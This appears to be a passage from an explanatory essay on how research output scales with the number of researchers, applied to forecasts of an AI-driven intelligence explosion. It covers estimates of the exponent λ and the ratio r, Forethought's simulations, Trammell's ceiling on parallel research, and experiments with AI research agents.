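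An estimate of λ can be low for reasons other than crowding. Erdil and colleagues point out that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents without any change in research. If an economist measures research input by patents, technology will then seem to respond very little to research, and the estimate will be too low.

Erdil and colleagues made their own estimates for six fields. In the table, the ranges for American productivity and for Stockfish, a chess program, are 90 percent intervals calculated from their standard errors. Erdil and colleagues reported the other 90 percent ranges themselves.

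| Field | λ | Range for λ | λ/β | Range for λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American productivity | 1.33 | −0.02 to 2.68 | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| Stockfish | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.02 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.65 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solving logic problems | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11.3 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
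| Linear programming | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.77 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The American data don't rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research input had no effect on productivity. Erdil and colleagues refitted their model to 100 simulated histories, and six of the fits gave a negative λ. The table's range for the ratio excludes those six, because a negative λ would mean that more research slows progress.

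For the last four fields, the researchers had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they used the number of people publishing papers as the research input. A single average can't separate two exponents, so they combined it with a broad starting assumption in which λ had a median of 1 and a 90 percent range from 0.08 to 12.7. The data narrowed this range only modestly, so the central values of λ for these fields are weak evidence. The data narrowed the range for the ratio much more.

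The estimate of λ for Stockfish is by far the most precise. Programmers have updated Stockfish often, and Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency from 2013 to 2024. Research input and efficiency also moved together less closely than in the American data. With λ at 0.39, doubling research input raises the pace of progress by about 31 percent.

But the input was the number of test runs a day on the project's testing network, so the estimate reflects the effect of testing capacity more than the effect of programmers. People may also have run more tests when improvements seemed within reach, in which case the estimate would mix the effect of testing with the effect of having good ideas to test. Erdil and colleagues had no way to correct for this.

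Estimates of the ratio depend on what counts as research. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in effort when they counted all the main firms. Other ways of adding up the spending gave rises of 8-fold to 26-fold, and counting only Intel gave a 347-fold rise. The rate of progress was the same in every case, so when the measured rise in effort is larger, the extra research seems to have achieved less and the estimate of the ratio is lower.

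*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the same formula to AI research and also estimates ratios instead of separate exponents. Its central estimate is that AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient each time cumulative research input doubles, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52). Other published central estimates for software, which Tadepalli lists for comparison, lie between about 0.8 and 4. None of these figures is enough to calculate how much AI research would speed up if the number of researchers rose a thousandfold next month.

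### What an exponent of 0.4 would mean

If the rest of the formula stays fixed, multiplying the number of researchers by k multiplies the pace of progress by k^λ, so small differences in λ change the pace a lot when k is large.

| λ | Pace with 2 times the researchers | With 50 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 10 | 63 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 19 | 178 |
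| 1 | 2.0 | 50 | 1,000 |

AI forecasters often use values around 0.4 to 0.6, and they disagree about whether 0.4 is plausible. At 0.4, a company that multiplied its research staff by 50 would make progress about five times as fast. If it instead made its existing researchers think and work 50 times as fast, and nothing else held them back, it would make progress 50 times as fast.

Taken literally, an exponent of 0.4 means that 1,000 researchers achieve no more than one average researcher working 16 times as fast. This is hard to believe of a real laboratory, because the lone researcher would do only 16 years of work in a year and would have to cover every speciality. With an exponent of 0.2, the lone researcher would have to work only four times as fast to match the thousand.

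An exponent of 0.4 sounds more reasonable when it describes a smaller change. It implies that 1,000 researchers achieve as much as 100 who work 2.5 times as fast. Someone can accept this and still reject the claim that 1,000 researchers are only 16 times as fast as one, if the exponent falls as the team grows. For example, the exponent might be 0.9 between one researcher and ten, 0.7 between ten and 100, and 0.4 between 100 and 1,000. The full team would then be 100 times as fast as one researcher, even though growing from 100 to 1,000 made it only 2.5 times as fast.

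### Too many researchers or too few chips

Some of the disagreement comes from people using λ for different things. AI researchers need computing power for their experiments. If a company adds researchers but no chips, each can run fewer experiments, and progress may speed up less even if nobody duplicates anyone else's work.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) separates these effects. In its simplest calculation, the pace of progress is proportional to

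L^0.5 × C^0.5

where C is the computing power for experiments and L is the amount of useful research labour. Because of duplication, L grows only as the 0.6 power of the number of researchers working in parallel. With C fixed, the exponent on the number of researchers is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Forethought treats anything from 0.15 to 0.6 as plausible for this combined figure.

Thirty times as many researchers would then raise the pace by a factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Making every researcher think 30 times as fast would raise it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Faster researchers don't add to the duplication, but they still have to share the same chips.

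The right exponent therefore depends on the comparison. In Forethought's calculation, having 30 times as many researchers is equivalent to having the original ones think 30^0.6, or 7.7, times as fast. The shortage of chips doesn't change this figure because it holds back both groups equally. But 0.3 is the right exponent for estimating how much 30 times as many researchers would speed up progress with the same chips.

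When a forecaster quotes an exponent of 0.4 without saying what it covers, readers can reach very different estimates. If the figure already includes the shortage of chips, 1,000 times the staff gives 16 times the pace. If it covers only duplicated work, Forethought's assumption about chips would halve it to 0.2, and the same increase in staff would give only four times the pace.

Historical data are of limited help in isolating the effect of adding researchers alone, because organisations usually bought more equipment as they hired more people. The spending data that Bloom and colleagues used cover equipment and materials as well as salaries, so an exponent from such data describes what happens when people and equipment increase together. Forethought assumed its values of 0.6 and 0.5, and in its essay it describes the whole model as a rough calculation.

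### A constant exponent and a falling one

Economists call the percentage gain in speed from one percent more workers an *elasticity*. In the idea production function, the elasticity with respect to research input is λ, which stays the same however large the field becomes. In the earlier sections' models of single jobs, the elasticity falls as the team grows.

When one person collects the subtotals, a job takes about n/p + p steps. One percent more workers cut the first term by about one percent and raise the second by one percent, so the gain in speed is

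(n/p − p)/(n/p + p) percent

For a million numbers, adding 1 percent more workers increases speed by 0.98 percent when there are 100 workers and by 0.6 percent when there are 500. It has no effect at 1,000 workers, which is the optimal number, √n. At 2,000 workers, it reduces speed by 0.6 percent.

Under Amdahl's law, the elasticity is the share of the team's time that goes on work it can divide:

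((1 − s)/p)/(s + (1 − s)/p)

This also falls towards zero as the team grows, but it never becomes negative. In the polling example, where s is 5 percent, it is 0.5 with 19 interviewers and about 0.02 with 1,000.

These models can look identical in a small test. Suppose a manager finds that one percent more workers would make a team 0.4 percent faster. A power law with λ = 0.4 fits this result. So does Amdahl's law, if the team now spends 60 percent of its time on steps it can't divide. The single collector fits too, if adding up the list takes 70 percent of the time and collecting takes 30 percent. The table shows the speed each model predicts for a larger team, compared with the present one.

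| Size of the team | Power law, λ = 0.4 | Amdahl's law | Single collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as large | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 2 times | 1.32 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 10 times | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 times | 16 | 1.7 | 0.003 |

If the manager hires 10 percent more people, the three predictions differ by less than half a percentage point, which ordinary variation would probably hide. With 1,000 times as many people, the power law predicts that the job will go 16 times as fast, Amdahl's law that it will go two thirds faster, and the single-collector model that it will take about 300 times as long. A good estimate of λ for small changes therefore isn't enough to predict the effect of a thousandfold change.

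The power law also sets no upper limit on the speedup. At λ = 0.4, it implies that about 800 million times as many researchers could do ten years of research in a day. This can't be right for research that depends on experiments lasting weeks, or on a chain of discoveries in which each one needs the last. A constant exponent can describe research only over some range of workforce sizes, and the formula doesn't specify where that range ends.

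### Many projects and better organisation

Economists still have good reason to use a power law, because a field of research usually includes many separate projects. New researchers can start new projects instead of joining crowded ones, just as ten people can add up ten separate lists without slowing each other down. If there were always another equally good project to start, λ could be 1 for the whole field even if each project had an optimal team size.

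λ can be lower because each additional project is less valuable than the last. Suppose every project needs a team of the same size and managers start with the best ones. If the jth best project is worth j^(−0.6) times as much as the best, the hundredth is worth about one sixteenth as much as the first. With many projects, the total value of the first N grows roughly as N^0.4, so the field behaves almost as if λ were 0.4, even though teams are no larger and no work is duplicated.

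This defence works best for a whole economy, where a better seed and a better aircraft engine are each useful on their own. Several economists have suggested that the extra research went into more products, so the number of researchers per product hardly changed. Bloom and colleagues tested this by studying single products and found that research effort had often risen there too, as it did for chips. The defence is also weaker when many projects serve one goal, such as a better AI model, because somebody has to combine the improvements and check that they work together.

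Bloom and colleagues expected duplication and the shortage of talent to matter more if research doubled within a year than if it grew gradually. Over decades, researchers can set up journals, train specialists and divide old subjects into new ones, so λ may be higher in the long run than in the short run.

For example, when workers add up a million numbers, going from 1,000 workers to 10,000 slows the job down if there is still one collector, but makes it 6.7 times as fast if the manager also adds a middle layer. An economist who saw only the best arrangement at each size would therefore find an exponent of 0.83.

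Further reorganisation keeps increasing the speed, but the exponent continues to fall. It is 0.74 for the increase from 10,000 workers to 100,000 with groups of ten, and 0.62 for the increase from there to 500,000 workers who add in pairs. A power law with a fixed exponent would fit part of this range fairly well but would increasingly overestimate the gains beyond it.

The 23-fold rise in American research effort took place over several decades, so its effects include any reorganisation during that time. A company could start thousands of copies of an AI researcher within days, and the short-run exponent would apply until those copies had found a good way to divide the work. Agents might reorganise much faster than universities and firms do, but the historical data contain no increase in research that was both so large and so sudden.

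## Whether more AI researchers would speed up AI progress

AI companies may soon be able to run very large numbers of AI researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. If the AI researchers improve AI software, the same chips can run even more of them, and they can then improve the software again. This loop is called an *intelligence explosion* if progress keeps getting faster, so that years of advances take months or less.

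### When the loop accelerates

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the case that the loop could overcome the growing difficulty of research. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes a short derivation of the condition for this. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. If C is the computing power for running them, research input is R = CA. The idea production function from the previous section becomes

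dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β. Forecasters usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Each doubling of A doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, but it also makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long.

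| λ | β | r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | The same |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter |

In the last row, if the first doubling takes a month, infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 months. Forecasters call this a singularity, though they expect something to stop the process before software becomes infinitely good. The formula might still describe a large part of the improvement up to that point.

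The ratio r is also the quantity that researchers can best estimate from historical data. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after AI took over all the research, and nothing else held the research back, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

### Forethought's simulation

In Forethought's 2025 simulation, AI replaces each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. The company gets no more chips. Because progress also depends on experiments, the exponent on the number of researchers is again 0.5λ, and r is 0.5λ/β. The simulation draws four quantities at random from these ranges:

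| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress at the start | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on the number of parallel researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

As software approaches its limits, r falls, and progress eventually slows. In 57 percent of the simulations, at least three years' worth of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18 percent, at least ten years' worth happened in that time. Forethought warns readers not to trust the exact numbers.

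The median r of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement. Forethought started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, doubled it because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, and raised it again to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training. It then lowered the figure to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger machines to exploit, and to 1.2 because returns would worsen by 2030. The doubling is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small AI experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With a factor of 1.7 instead of 2 and the same later adjustments, r would be about 1.0, and progress would neither speed up nor slow down.

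If r is fixed, λ doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, but it greatly affects how fast progress happens. The next table uses Forethought's equations with r held at 1.2 to show how long software would take to become a million times as efficient. At the recent pace, that would take about five years.

| λ | Speed-up at the start | Months for a millionfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 5.6 |
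| 0.6 | 15 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 30 | 1.2 |

The simulated times are longer because r falls during the simulation. Even so, someone who is sure of r but unsure of λ could be wrong about the timing by a factor of about five.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

These calculations all assume that λ stays the same regardless of the number of researchers. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible, because a constant exponent puts no limit on the pace of progress. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably in several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to build it first.

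Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling, M, to the usual model. M is the largest research effort that people or AI systems can use productively at one time with existing tools:

usable research input = the smaller of R and M

Better tools for dividing, coordinating and combining work raise the ceiling on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. Trammell calls these tools "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's agent teams as an example. He thinks research in the past was usually limited by the number of researchers rather than by ways to use them. If so, we can learn little about the ceiling from past growth rates.

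After AI takes over research, the pace of progress depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than steady exponential growth requires, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If it rises just fast enough for steady growth, automation can raise the growth rate but can't keep it rising.

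These cases fit into the earlier formula if the ceiling M grows as A^θ while the number of researchers grows as A. Once the number of researchers exceeds M, the growth rate is proportional to A^(θλ−β). Progress accelerates only if θr is greater than 1, so a slowly rising ceiling has the same effect as a lower r.

| θ, if r = 1.2 | Growth of the ceiling when researchers increase tenfold | Result |
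|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | At least 10-fold | Progress accelerates as in the usual model |
| Between 0.83 and 1 | 6.8-fold to 10-fold | Progress accelerates more slowly |
| 0.83 | 6.8-fold | Steady exponential growth |
| Below 0.83 | Less than 6.8-fold | Progress slows down |

With a higher r, the ceiling doesn't have to rise as fast. If r is 1.9, the ceiling needs to rise only about 3.4-fold for each tenfold increase in researchers.

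### Why there would be a ceiling

Trammell describes two limits on how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and both also apply to smaller teams. Experiments include steps that must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips can't make an individual experiment finish sooner. Researchers also have to coordinate their plans and combine what they find.

A company couldn't get around this by trying every possible model at once. Trammell considers an AI model with ten trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. With today's storage technology, a device that held them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

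Waiting steps limit the feedback loop in another way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers how long each round of the loop takes, from one AI system to a better successor. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into a year. Each brings a finite improvement, so there can be no singularity however many researchers take part. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, but probably only until developers could no longer shorten the rounds.

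Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can now take three months or more. Developers could improve one model repeatedly after its main training, or use more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability with less training. It is unclear how far either approach could go. In one version of its simulation, Forethought made developers use part of their software progress to shorten training runs. This version assumes that developers can keep shortening them, and it led to the same overall conclusion.

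### How high the ceiling might be

Even if there is a ceiling on how much adding researchers can speed up progress, it might be too high to matter. Trammell accepts that AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, partly because new copies need little training. Switching from human to AI researchers could therefore raise the ceiling a lot in one step. Forethought adds that copies might exchange their internal states directly instead of writing to each other, and guesses that this could make large teams three to ten times as capable.

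But the number of researchers could also grow very quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that companies could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after a little more than a year. The number of people working to improve computer chips took decades to grow that much, which gave them time to develop design software and divide the field into specialities.

Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 times the initial AI workforce and never rises. With Forethought's median values, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 3 percent less time than the one before until the workforce reached the ceiling. After that, each doubling would take 19 percent longer than the one before. The ceiling would not affect the first thousandfold improvement, but the second would take about three times as long as it would without a ceiling. A high ceiling can therefore allow a period of dramatic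 progress even if it rules out a singularity.

Progress could also speed up without more researchers, because each copy might think faster or better. Forethought cites a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective computing power (which counts better software as if it were extra chips) might bring 1,000 times as many copies, each four times as fast and significantly more capable. In Forethought's formula, the extra copies would make progress about eight times as fast, and the extra speed would double that rate. If the ceiling made all the extra copies useless, the factor of eight would disappear, but the gains from speed and ability would remain.

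Trammell suggests that 100 Einsteins, all with the same biases, might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of an AI model could have the same problem, but better thinking could make them less alike. Developers can also alter an AI model far more easily than a human brain, so future AI teams could be more varied than human ones.

### Companies with fewer, slower researchers

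One way to guess what many fast researchers could achieve is to imagine having fewer, slower ones. Greenblatt and Eli Lifland developed this idea, known as the "slow corporations" thought experiment. In Forethought's version, a leading AI company has 30 times fewer researchers, and each thinks 30 times more slowly. If its progress would be much slower than today's, then 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast might make progress much faster. Chan and colleagues make a similar argument with researchers who are ten times fewer or slower.

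The argument works if the relationship between thinking speed and progress is a power law, because a power law is symmetrical. With Forethought's exponent of 0.5, thinking 30 times more slowly makes progress 5.5 times slower, and thinking 30 times faster makes it 5.5 times faster. But suppose a project's time is split equally between thinking and waiting for experiments. If everyone thought 30 times more slowly, the project would take 15.5 times as long, but if they thought 30 times faster, it would finish only 1.9 times as fast, because the experiments would still take as long as before. A large slowdown in the imaginary company is therefore weak evidence for a large speed-up in the real one.

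Each researcher has 30 times as many chips in the smaller company and a thirtieth as many in the larger one, so shortages that don't exist now could become the main obstacle in the larger company. Companies also decide how many people to hire based on the chips they have, so losing researchers would probably hurt more than gaining the same proportion would help.

A defender can answer that it would be a coincidence if the gains ended just above the speed and number of today's human researchers. Companies stop hiring when another person is no longer worth the salary, which can happen long before extra people stop being useful. Forethought also cites interviews for the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI researchers guessed they would work 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. If so, ten times as many researchers could share the same chips and make progress six times as fast,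 as long as they didn't duplicate each other's work or lose time coordinating.

### Four agents waiting for their experiments

A recent project shows how much of an AI researcher's time can be spent waiting. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four agents, each using Claude Opus 5.5 and eight GPUs, the job of training a small language model. The agents started with a version of Qwen3-4B that had learned only to continue text, and had to make it better at tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. After 104 hours, they had raised its average score from 15.9 to 67.3, about level with the 66.5 of the version that Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions.

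The agents spent 87 percent of session time waiting for training or testing jobs and about 9 percent thinking or using tools. A typical agent turn took four seconds, while a full evaluation took 26 minutes and a typical reinforcement-learning job took 1.6 hours. If the agents had thought instantly but run the same jobs, each session could have gone at most 1/0.87, or about 1.15, times as fast. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, because faster thinking can't shorten the waiting.

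More agents on the same GPUs wouldn't have helped much either, since jobs occupied 93 percent of the available GPU hours. GPUs were idle for lack of work from their agents for less than 1 percent of the available hours. More GPUs could have run more sessions or experiments at once, but many of the training stages depended on earlier ones. The agents first trained the model on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, then averaged the results of different agents, and finally trained the averaged model on its own best answers. Each agent's first full round of training on examples took between 4.4 and 8.5 hours.

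The benefit of extra sessions would also depend on whether the agents tried different things. Within the first hour, all four chose the same public collection of worked solutions as their main data source, and it made up 76 to 87 percent of the public data in each agent's first mixture. They rarely explored alternatives, and Zhou and colleagues consider this lack of variety the clearest limit on what the agents achieved.

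Sharing results helped. Of the models that led to the final one, the best trained by a single agent scored 61.7 in the tests during the project, and combining several agents' models raised the score to 65.5. After the first 21 hours, every new best model combined work from more than one agent. But Zhou and colleagues ran only one team, so nobody knows how long a single agent would have needed to reach the same score.

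The limit of 1.15 holds only if the agents run the same jobs. Agents that think faster could use the extra thinking to choose better experiments or make the training programs more efficient. The project also used a small model and a fixed number of GPUs. In research with shorter experiments, thinking would take up a larger share of the time. At the largest scale, where a single training run can last months, thinking might take up an even smaller share than it did in this project.

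How much a shortage of chips would hold back extra researchers is still uncertain. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated in two ways whether researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. They found that researchers can in one estimate, but not in the other, which accounts for the growing size of leading models. Chan and colleagues think, based on limited data, that better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

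### Choosing better experiments

If experiments take most of the time, an agent can save more by needing fewer of them than by thinking faster. Researchers call the ability to choose good problems and experiments "research taste". In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one part of it, designing experiments and interpreting their results. In eight tasks, an AI model or a human expert chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them one at a time on a single GPU.

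The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A researcher who is twice as efficient reaches the same score in half the GPU time. If an agent were 2.3 times as efficient as those in the Athanor project, its waiting time would fall from 87 percent of the original session to 38 percent, and the whole session would take about half as long. Making better choices would therefore speed up the session far more than thinking instantly would.

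Jaffe and Sherburn stress that saving time in a series of experiments isn't equivalent to having more GPUs. A longer series gives a researcher more rounds to learn from results, whereas more GPUs only allow more experiments per round. Better research taste therefore reduces the delay from running experiments one after another, which extra researchers can't remove.

Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. The tasks had quick, clear feedback, which much research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the three-month trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting tool, its estimated probability that better taste alone would lead to a singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the trend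 will continue and carry over to research at leading companies.

### What the newest models assume about numbers

In the idea production function, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that, if so, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this conclusion, Tadepalli separates efficiency, which determines how much work AI can do on the tasks it has mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Adding copies of an AI gets more work done on the tasks it has mastered but doesn't enable it to do new ones.

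Progress accelerates in this model only if r exceeds 1 for both efficiency and capability. The r for efficiency is the 1.07 from the previous section, and the central estimate for capability is 3.45. When the uncertain inputs were varied at random, both values exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases, and only the capability value did in another 37 percent. Tadepalli doesn't treat the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too uncertain.

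Both versions of r are proportional to λ, which Tadepalli assumes is constant. A small fall in λ could therefore change the outcome. If λ were 10 percent lower for a huge AI workforce than for the human teams in the data, the efficiency figure would fall from 1.07 to 0.96. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it doesn't cover the main delay in the Athanor project.

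Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add links between fields. Better software can speed up research on chips, for example, and a richer economy can pay for more research of every kind. In a simple simulation where AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, a singularity follows within six years. They find that tasks AI can't yet do don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. But their model, like the others Trammell criticises, sets no limit on how many researchers can be useful at once. The extra money could buy chips for more agents, but it wouldn't by itself remove the steps that must happen in order.

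In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff, Trammell and colleagues (2026) don't assume that λ is constant. They ask whether AI now speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. By their rough calculation, this requires each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents became available, but think it has been rising. Even if it passes 15 percent, the acceleration could be temporary, because the figure might fall once there are many more AI researchers.

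### Two ways to measure the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is a suitable problem. The experiment would have to separate the efficiency lost by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

In one design, researchers would start a group of ten agents and a group of 100 from the same program. They would record the larger group's progress after one day, then let the smaller group continue until it caught up. If the smaller group took five days in total, ten times as many agents gave a speedup of 5, or a λ of about 0.7. Both groups would have made the same amount of progress, so the growing difficulty would affect them equally. Repeating the test with 1,000 and 10,000 agents would show whether λ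 falls towards zero. Each agent would need its own share of chips, or the test would partly measure a shortage of chips. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much they raise the maximum speedup.

Agents can already do this kind of work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, in a version of the contest that counts training steps. They reduced the number of steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that each additional 1 percent improvement in the speedrun costs about $2,500 in human labour. But the agents' runs averaged only about 1.4 GPU hours each. Even if many researchers could usefully work on this contest at once, that wouldn't guarantee the same for research that depends on months of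 training.

A second test, from the technical paper behind Trammell's essay, uses the contest's past records. Suppose ten successive improvements each cut the training time by 10 percent, leaving 35 percent of the original time. Researchers could add each improvement on its own to the original program. If each still saved 10 percent, ten people might have found them all at the same time. If each worked only with the previous one in place, the ten formed a chain that extra people couldn't have shortened. In the first section's terms, the number of improvements is like the work, and the longest chain of dependent improvements is like the span.

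According to METR's (2026) history of the records, the third record used Muon, a training method that contestants invented during the speedrun, while the 29th used an existing software library. Somebody could have tried an outside idea as soon as it was available, whatever other contestants were doing. Inventions are harder to judge, because a change might work on the original program even though nobody would have thought of it without seeing earlier results. Testing changes on the original program could therefore make past research look more parallel than it was. It could also make research look less parallel than it could have been, because a larger team might have found different improvements that didn't depend on each other.
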